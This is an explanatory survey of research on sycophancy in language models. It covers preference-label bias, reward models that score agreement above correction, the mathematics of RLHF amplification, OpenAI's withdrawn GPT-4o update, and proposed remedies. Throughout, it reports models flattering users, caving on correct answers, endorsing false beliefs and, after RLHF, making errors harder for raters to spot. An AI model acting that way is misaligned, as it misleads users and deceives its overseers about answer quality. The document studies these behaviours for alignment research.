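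If the user had guessed "No", agreeing would have been correct. A test for sycophancy therefore has to check both whether the user is right and whether the model agrees.

### What raters rewarded in Anthropic's early data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five chatbots it tested. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

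To find out whether preference labels encouraged this, they took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's early public dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic, better written, or closer to the beliefs that the user had stated or implied. The researchers then fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

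P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is a weight that measures how much the feature matters when the answers are equal on everything else. On held-out comparisons, the formula predicted 71.3% of choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

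No single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, which would turn an even choice into 56–44. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal. Because they rewarded both truth and agreement, a false answer could win if it gained enough from agreeing with the user.

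The analysis controls for truthfulness using only GPT-4's judgments. If GPT-4 judged persuasive falsehoods to be true, the formula would have attributed some of the effect of agreement to truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. For each misconception, they had a language model write 4,096 answers endorsing it and kept the highest-scoring one. The Claude 2 reward model scored these endorsements above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers who could not look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not written the prompts and had no beliefs of their own to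 defend in them, so some of their errors probably came from failing to notice that a persuasive answer was false.

### When the user deserves agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the agreement that raters reward is deserved. The study sampled three preference datasets and kept the exchanges in which the user made a claim. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what they said. In a check of 299 answers, the model's judgments of which ones agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

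The three datasets are the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used, Community Alignment, and data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers.

| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
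| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters favoured agreement in all three datasets, but often most strongly when the user was right. For valid factual claims, they preferred the more agreeable answer by about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, that preference was only 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, and raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena visitors, however, favoured the more agreeable answer to invalid moral claims by 23.4 points, more than for valid factual ones.

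Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters like flattery and models learn to flatter. But if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may still learn to score agreement itself higher, and then do the same when users are wrong. The study did not include training models on the three datasets, so it can't show how much sycophancy each would produce.

### How people rate an AI that takes their side

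Experiments can test the same preference more directly by randomly giving people agreeable or critical answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being someone in a conflict whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some participants got replies that approved of what they had done, and others got replies that disapproved.

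Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. Those who had received them in the first imagined-conflict study or the live chat also trusted the AI more and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. The replies changed how people saw the conflict too:

| | Imagined conflict, varying the AI's tone | Imagined conflict, varying the stated author | Own conflict, live chat |
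|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Each percentage compares people who got an approving reply with people who got a disapproving one. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone made no significant difference to these judgments. Telling people that a human had written the reply did not change their judgments either, although they rated those replies more highly.

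These results help explain why ratings can mislead a developer. The approving replies made people less willing to apologise, but those people also rated the replies higher, and many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". The experiments had no neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as approval, so the preference for approving replies may partly be a dislike of being told off.

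In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and an ordinary version with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version gave correct answers 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. About 200 people then each discussed three political questions with one of the versions, and about 200 others each used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

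People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. Making the chatbot more sycophantic did not significantly raise its ratings above those of the ordinary version. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so a modest gain could have gone undetected. Still, the results suggest that users penalise a chatbot for being less agreeable than usual more than they reward it for being more agreeable.

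The effects on users were also smaller than in the conflict experiments. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in how good the final emails were, though people who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to become less confident in their opinions. Sycophancy may do more harm when the user starts out mistaken. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, a 2025 experiment with novices on problem-solving tasks, a less sycophantic chatbot turned more of the novices' wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones.

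All these people rated a single assistant, whereas most preference labels come from choosing between two answers. Seeing a correction next to a flattering answer might make the flattery easier to spot or make the correction seem harsher.

### From a small preference to a large change

Shapira and colleagues work out how training can enlarge a weak preference, such as 56–44 or 60–40, which may help explain how a model comes to back down on 98% of questions. They start with raters' choices between an answer that endorses a user's false belief and one that corrects it.

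The raters' tilt toward agreement can be measured as the log-odds that they choose the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs that contain one agreeing and one correcting answer. If they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every such pair, the tilt is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. With unlimited labels, and raters whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers then get a reward 0.41 higher than correcting ones on average. If the choices fit the model imperfectly, a large enough tilt still guarantees a reward gap in the same direction.

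Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without producing such a gap. Suppose 90% of them beat corrections 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the absurd ones have log-odds of about −4.6, which pulls the average log-odds down to −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average.

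The next step is optimisation. If training reaches the exact maximum of its objective, the probability of each answer becomes

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

where π₀ is again the starting model, r the reward and Z the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This β is the inverse of the one in the RLHF objective given earlier, so a larger value means stronger optimisation, and β = 5 here corresponds to a penalty of 0.2 there.

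Suppose the starting model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, or at odds of 0.25. Raters prefer agreement 60–40, so each agreeing answer scores 0.41 more than each correcting one. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The new odds are 1.9, so the model endorses the belief about 65% of the time. A 56–44 preference would raise the rate to about 45%.

Real answers do not all have one of two scores. Shapira and colleagues prove a general formula for the change:

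rate after training − rate before = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

A is 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. If agreeing answers have a higher average exp(βr) than correcting ones, the covariance is positive and agreement increases. In the example, exp(βr) is 7.59 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.59, or 1.055. Dividing this by Z, which is 2.319, gives an increase of 0.455, so the agreement rate rises from 20% to about 65%.

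Because of the factor 0.2 × 0.8, the effect of training depends on how often the starting model endorses the false belief. Training can't amplify an endorsement that never occurs, and it would raise a 1% endorsement rate to only about 7%.

When optimisation is weak, the average reward gap determines whether agreement rises or falls. Stronger optimisation gives much more weight to the highest-scoring answers. In the example with the absurd answers, very light optimisation would reduce agreement a little, because the average gap is negative. With β = 5, training would almost eliminate the absurd answers while favouring the other agreeing ones, and the agreement rate would rise from 20% to 63%. Shapira and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which a few corrections score so highly that strong optimisation reduces agreement even though the average gap favours it.

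### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. They then scored all 128 with public reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons.

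The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for models with 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, so increasing model size within this range did not solve the problem. Tone may explain some of the difference in scores, because the researchers had given separate instructions for the two kinds of answer, and the agreeing ones may have sounded more encouraging.

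They then tested whether the gap predicts how optimisation changes the answers. Another model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest, a method called best-of-N sampling. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less often on the others.

In a separate comparison across all the prompts, a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its starting version, even though most prompts favour correction. This may be because a low rate of agreement has much more room to rise than to fall. The table extends the example above, with a starting rate of 20% and a tilt of 60–40 in either direction. The last column assumes that 35% of prompts favour agreement.

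| Strength of optimisation (β) | Agreement where raters favour agreement | Agreement where raters favour correction | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% | 19% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% | 25% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% | 33% |

The average rate of agreement falls slightly with light training but rises well above its starting level with strong training, even though the raters favour correction on almost two thirds of prompts.

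Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed effects in 2023. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when they used Claude 2's reward model for best-of-N sampling on an earlier model, repeated mistakes became less common. The models were sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels cannot be the only cause.

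### Why a model of past decisions does not do this

Loan officers can also over-reward irrelevant details. Suppose they approve 60% of applicants who mention a local sports club and 40% of equally reliable applicants who don't. A model trained on their decisions learns to score the two groups 0.6 and 0.4. A cutoff between those scores would widen the gap in approvals, but the model can't change how many applicants mention a club.

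Unlike the bank's model, which only assesses applications, a language model in RLHF writes the answers that the reward model scores, so it can agree with the user in all of them.

Applicants can produce a similar effect if they discover what the bank's model favours and start mentioning the club. But this depends on what applicants find out and choose to do, whereas RLHF training is itself a search for high-scoring answers.

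### Higher scores without better answers

Optimisation can exploit other things besides agreement. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the general problem, called reward over-optimisation, using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores for the answers kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell, because the answers had begun to exploit errors in the smaller models.

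In that experiment the labels were correct by definition and only the copy was faulty, so a more accurate copy would have helped. But sycophancy can arise even if the reward model copies its raters perfectly, because the raters themselves favour agreement. Consistent with this, Shapira and colleagues later found that larger reward models favoured agreement about as often as smaller ones.

Wen and colleagues (2024) found a related problem when they had people check answers to reading and programming questions under a time limit. After RLHF, people were more likely to accept a model's answers as correct, but the answers were not correct more often. The training had made mistakes harder to notice. The answers were more convincing without appealing to what the user already believed, as sycophancy does, but in both cases raters' approval went up without a matching gain in quality.

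### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

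The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift.

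A small change in how the signals are weighted can make training favor agreement over correction. Suppose a correction scores 0.3 higher than an agreeing answer on the primary signal, but the agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher on users' clicks. If clicks count half as much as the primary signal, the correction still leads by 0.05. If they count equally, the agreeing answer leads by 0.2, and training starts to favor it.

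OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. It did well on automatic tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval had already served as a reward in training, so a trial that relied on it again was likely to miss an error that the reward had helped to cause.

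This is the clearest public case of user ratings contributing to sycophancy in a major product, but it is OpenAI's own account, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory of users sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a similar effect in 14 models. Putting a short profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with no further training. Some of the sycophancy users encounter therefore comes from what a model is told about them rather than from preference labels.

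### What might reduce it

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. In the 60–40 example, λ is 0.41, which cancels the reward gap. The model then endorses the belief 20% of the time, as it did before training, so the penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy but does not remove what was already there.

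Shapira and colleagues did not test this formula in training. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N sampling then produced fewer sycophantic answers. Nobody has shown that the minimal version preserves more of the other benefits of RLHF than a cruder penalty would. Both penalties require a reliable way to detect agreement. The minimal version also requires a way to tell when the user is wrong, since a penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. Strong optimisation may also produce answers that endorse a belief without triggering the detector, for example by including only the facts that support it.

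Sharma and colleagues tested a simpler change. Before the Claude 2 reward model scored an answer, they inserted a short exchange in which the user asked for the truth and the assistant promised to give it. Best-of-N sampling with the modified model consistently chose less sycophantic answers than sampling with the original. The modified model still fell well short of an ideal judge that always prefers the truth.

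Another proposal is to have someone other than the prompt's writer compare the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who label answers to their own questions favour agreement more, because they share the mistaken belief and see the agreeing answer as correct. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own prompts, is consistent with this. But those visitors also saw different models and questions from the raters in the other datasets, so the comparison does not test the conjecture. Independent raters can favour agreement too. The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study sometimes preferred answers that endorsed somebody else's misconception. A proper test would have prompt writers and other people label the same pairs of answers, then train a separate reward model on each group's labels.

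Developers could also replace human raters with a language model that follows a rubric. This removes the rater's wish for approval, but the rubric's wording can still favor agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

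They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics for 20 such values, and on 20 opposite rubrics that played those values down. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups grew during training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and with 20 values chosen at random the differences went in both directions. The result shows that AI feedback can reward agreement, but doesn't show that it usually does. One advantage of a rubric over a rater's habits is that a developer can read it and delete the offending line.

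Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that labels should record what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. Errors such as a false statement or a contradiction are easier to define and check than overall quality, so in Cheng's view labels that record them should unintentionally reward agreement less. The paper presents this as a theory and reports no experiments of its own. The theory is most plausible for questions with a known answer, where an automatic check would keep a rater's preferences out of the label. The method would help less when someone asks whether they treated a friend badly, because whoever labels the answer first has to decide whether approving of that person's behavior is an error.

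Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest keeping human labels but checking before training whether raters favour agreement with false or unsupported claims, and giving those comparisons less weight if they do. They did not test whether this produces a less sycophantic model. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and allowing behaviour problems to block a launch even when users' ratings are good. Such tests can catch a sycophantic model before release, but they do not change the labels.

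## Whether the label is the target or a stand-in for it

A label can be a correct record and still mislead a developer who trains a model on it. The entry "declined" may accurately record a bank's decision on a loan application, but it may be false if a developer reads it as a prediction that the applicant would have defaulted. Similarly, a conviction settles a defendant's legal status unless a higher court overturns it, even if the jury believed a witness who lied. Past convictions are therefore the target for a lawyer who wants to know how similar cases will end, but a proxy for someone who wants to know who committed the crimes.

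Two identical labels can also be wrong in different ways. A loan officer might record "declined" for two applicants for different reasons. The first applicant is 17 and the bank lends only to adults, so the officer is applying a rule, and the decision is correct even if the applicant would have repaid. The second is an adult who seems likely to default, so the officer is making a prediction, which can turn out wrong.

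A preference label accurately records the rater's choice as long as the rater clicked the intended button. Whether it is wrong in any other way depends on what the developer wanted the rater to judge.

### Five possible targets of a preference label

Suppose a user asks whether a glass of wine before bed helps with sleep, and mentions that they recently started drinking one and now wake at three every night. Answer A cheerfully says the user can enjoy a glass because wine helps many people fall asleep, and advises seeing a doctor if the waking continues. Answer B explains that wine often wakes people later in the night and suggests two weeks without it. But it also falsely claims that the body needs a full day to clear one glass, when most people need only a few hours.

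| Possible target | Better answer | Reason | What would make the label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's taste | A | The rater likes its friendly tone | A misclick |
| The rater's considered judgment | B | On reflection, the rater sees that A doesn't explain the waking | Haste, or a sentence the rater missed |
| Compliance with written guidelines | A | The developer requires health answers to mention a doctor | A misread or misapplied guideline |
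| The user's interest | B | The user would sleep better without the wine | The other answer would have helped more |
| Truth | A | B contains a false statement | The chosen answer is less accurate |

The dataset records only whether the rater chose A or B. A rater who chose A may have liked its tone, followed the guidelines or spotted the false statement in B, and in each case the reward model learns to score the whole of A higher. Quality also covers more than truth, so a grader who counted omissions as well as errors might prefer B.

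Asking raters for "the more helpful answer" leaves the target unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These raters would seem to have different preferences when they had in fact answered different questions. A developer who built a personalised model for each of them would be fixing the wrong problem, because the instructions were unclear.

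### Labels as measurements

Social scientists often measure things they cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call these constructs and recommend that developers treat their labels as measurements of them. Measuring a construct always requires an assumption about how it relates to something observable. The simplest assumption is that the two are equal, as when a researcher treats a person's income as their socioeconomic status.

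Income can be hard to measure too. Britain's Universal Credit system, which pays welfare benefits, measured monthly income by adding up the wages a claimant received within a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, twice their actual monthly wage, and lose benefits as a result.

Jacobs and Wallach illustrate systematic error with the heights people give on dating websites. Both men and women exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would overstate people's heights and the gap between men and women. Label bias in hiring can work the same way. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer that uses past salaries to measure the quality of employees, which makes existing pay gaps between groups look like gaps in quality.

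In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) apply this view to the proxies that models learn to predict, such as loan default for creditworthiness and supervisors' reviews for job performance. An outcome label can therefore be a proxy too, as arrest is for crime. An illness or an inheritance can determine whether a borrower repays, regardless of how careful they are.

Raters' labels are also proxies in this framework, for example when people mark comments as toxic. These labels avoid the problem of selective labels, because calling a comment toxic doesn't stop anyone from judging it again. The framework covers predictive models rather than generative ones, but the same reasoning applies to reward models because they predict raters' choices.

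Guerdan and colleagues divide the developer's work into measurement, which links the proxy to the target, and prediction, which links the available information to the proxy. Testing a model on labels left out of its training checks only the prediction. If a reward model predicted 95% of raters' choices, the developer would still not know whether the raters favoured true answers.

In the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the developer imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what would still be worrying. A model that perfectly predicted loan officers' approvals would reproduce their bias against one district. One that perfectly predicted raters' choices would still reward sycophancy and, as Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests, convincing mistakes. But if a couple choose between two poems for their own wedding, a perfect prediction of their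 choice leaves little to worry about, so their choice is a plausible target.

Better measurement cannot settle every dispute about a label. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disagreements about how to measure a construct from disagreements about what it means. Two developers may agree that a helpful answer is one that solves the user's problem but disagree about whether raters can recognise one, which evidence could resolve. If one of them thinks a helpful answer should include unwelcome advice and the other does not, they disagree about values. Jacobs and Wallach want developers to have such arguments openly instead of leaving them implicit in a formula, where the people affected are unlikely to find them.

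### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

Developers can narrow the range of possible targets through the question they ask raters. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, in which raters give their own views, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply somebody else's rule. A researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that wants to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

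They demonstrated the difference with 60 raters and 200 Twitter posts. They randomly assigned each rater to one of three groups, and every rater labelled all the posts as hateful or not. The table gives the average agreement within each group and Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement.

| What the raters received | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
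| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement of 73.9% gives a low kappa because raters who chose labels at random, but used each one as often as this group did, would have agreed about 67% of the time. The third group disagreed about much the same posts as the first. Raters seem to have used their own opinions when they had to apply a rule but received little detail about it.

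Disagreement between raters means different things in the two kinds of labelling. If raters are applying a rule, it shows that somebody made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, and the developer can correct either. If raters are giving their opinions, disagreement may be what the developer wanted to record, and high agreement is not a sign of good data. Röttger and colleagues warn that most datasets fall between the two because their creators never decided which kind they wanted. The labels in such datasets neither represent the range of opinion well nor follow one standard consistently.

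Preference datasets vary in the same way. PRISM and Community Alignment mainly record opinions. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT had written instructions, so they came closer to applying a rule, but their modest agreement rate suggests that they still relied a good deal on their own judgment.

High agreement also doesn't show that the rule is good. Outsiders can read and criticise detailed guidelines, but it is often impossible to tell which guideline produced a particular label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record this, and proposes that they do. In the wine example, such a record would show whether the rater chose A because it mentioned a doctor or because B contained an error.

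### Asking about facts when the goal is a ruling

A developer can also ask a clear question that differs from the one the model will have to answer. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule they collected 2,000 images or short texts and had online workers label them under two conditions:

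- *Facts.* Twenty people per item said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. If a person reported any of the features, the researchers counted that as a violation.
- *Ruling.* Twenty people per item read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

The two methods should give the same results, because an item breaks the rule exactly when it has one of the features, but people who reported facts implied more violations under all four rules. For a typical item, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the conditions by about 10 percentage points for clothing and forum comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. Zewe gives the range as 8 to 20 points in *Study*, an article for MIT News. For some items, people who reported facts implied fewer violations, so the net excess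 was smaller, at less than 8 points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 for meals and dogs.

Knowing the rule also affected what people reported seeing. People judging violations reported 11 of the 12 features less often. The gap was often largest for borderline items. Among meals that divided the fact group, 63% received significantly different verdicts under the two conditions.

Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations. People asked about facts might have lacked context, so another group learned, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school, but their answers still implied more violations than those of people who saw the rule. Asking about the facts before or after the ruling made no significant difference, and neither did asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that people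 give others the benefit of the doubt when making a ruling because a wrong ruling, unlike a wrong description, could harm someone.

They then trained models on each set of labels and compared the models' predictions with direct rulings by people. The models trained on facts were less accurate and wrongly predicted violations more often. The loss in accuracy was similar to that from adding 20–40% label noise, or from removing 50–95% of the data.

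A cutoff can turn a moderate difference between two sets of labels into opposite decisions. Suppose 45% of people who read the meal policy judge that a certain lunch breaks it, while 60% of people asked about the ingredients describe the lunch in a way that implies a violation. If the school bans any lunch that a majority of labels mark as a violation, a model trained on the judgments would allow this lunch and a model trained on the descriptions would ban it.

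Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct rulings as correct because the purpose of such a model is to reproduce human judgment. A school that wanted to enforce its sugar limit without exceptions might reasonably prefer the verdicts built from facts. The study's rules were invented and its rulings had no consequences, so the gap between rulings and verdicts could be larger or smaller among real inspectors.

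Balagopalan and colleagues treat both types of question that Röttger and colleagues compared as factual, because deciding whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech is still a judgment about a feature of the post, even with detailed guidelines. They contrast both types with asking whether a post breaks a policy.

Their result may matter for chatbots trained with rubrics, which also divide a judgment into separate criteria. If a judge checks ten possible faults and deducts points for each, the total may be harsher than the verdict of a person who considers the whole answer and forgives a borderline fault. The experiments did not cover rubrics, but a developer could test this by collecting rubric totals and overall verdicts on the same answers.

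### What raters believe about the model

Raters' preferences may also depend on how capable they think the model is, which neither option shows. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short route along the edge of a cliff or a longer, safe one. The short route is better for a car that drives perfectly but not for one that sometimes swerves. A rater who overestimates the car may prefer the short route, and a car trained on that preference may then drive off the cliff.

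They model the rater's choice with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(α(V₁ − V₂))

V₁ and V₂ measure how good the actions in each clip are if the car afterwards drives as well as the rater expects. The larger α is, the more consistently the rater chooses the clip with the higher V. So two raters with the same values can choose different clips if they expect the car to drive differently afterwards.

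To test this, the researchers recruited 259 people online and assigned them to three groups. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of the car driving legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. The analysis included 46 people from each group who had passed attention checks, and counted only the answers they were extremely confident in.

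People who saw the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who saw the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Neither group differed significantly from people who watched no video, so the experiment shows that beliefs can shift choices but not what raters normally believe.

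Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage in a simplified setting where the model follows every preference exactly. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained model's total return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ, a number below 1, is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. The model loses at most δ each time it takes the wrong action, and the weights of all the steps add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the loss can't exceed 20.

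In a simulation on a small grid with cliffs, the model usually did best when the simulated raters had accurate beliefs about how often it moved at random. When it made random moves half the time, raters who expected this trained it to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who expected perfect control. But when it moved at random only 10% of the time, it did better with raters who expected perfect control than with raters whose beliefs were accurate.

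Something similar could happen with chatbots, though this experiment did not include any. A rater who thinks a chatbot is bad at arithmetic might prefer an answer that sends the user to a calculator, while one who trusts it might prefer a worked solution. Each could be right about which answer is better for the chatbot they imagine. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a model's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour during training. The behaviour that this particular model should learn is then a further target for the label, beyond the five in the wine example.

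### The case for preferences as the target

Developers could avoid many of these problems if satisfying people's preferences were the right goal for a model. The moral argument for this view is that people generally know their own aims better than a developer does, and that a chatbot that overrides their choices for their own good treats them as unable to run their own lives. People also disagree about religion, politics and what makes a good life, and they accept no common authority. Any standard a developer places above people's preferences will therefore be that of a particular person or group.

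RLHF can seem neutral between ethical views, because the values would come from whoever gives the feedback. Lambert and colleagues quote an influential 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues that called the approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm".

There is a mathematical argument as well, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out before criticising it. It relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so that a number called a utility can represent how much each of them values an outcome. Suppose also that people share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. The AI's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

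U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because someone who did not know which of these people they would be should consider each equally likely.

Neither argument supports ordinary preference labels. Harsanyi's sum depends on how much each person gains or loses, which the pooled choices in the Pell Grant example did not reflect. The argument from respect concerns people's authority over their own lives, so it applies to the user with the sleep problem but gives no special authority to a contractor who compares two answers to that user's question.

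### The case against, and the replies

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a user's own preferences are the wrong target. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, beauty or health. A preference records only that one option ranked above another. A user who chose an answer for its honesty may later choose a short, blunt one, but a user who chose the same answer for its detail may not. A model that learns the ranking without the reason may generalise in a way the user would reject.

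Some choices may have no ranking to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to say that either option is better, yet not consider them equal. A forced choice would still produce a label, which the reward model would turn into a difference between two scores.

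Preferences can also change for bad reasons. People can adapt to oppressive or addictive conditions until they want what those conditions offer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a chatbot can satisfy people's preferences by influencing what they want. A measure of satisfaction can't distinguish that chatbot from one that respects their choices. This is a practical concern because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise.

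Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their role. A general chatbot would follow the standard of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the person wants, leaves hard choices to them, respects their deeper values as well as their immediate request, and refuses to harm others. They argue that RLHF already works partly this way. Raters usually judge how well an answer meets a criterion such as harmlessness, so their labels are evidence about a standard, even though developers call them preferences.

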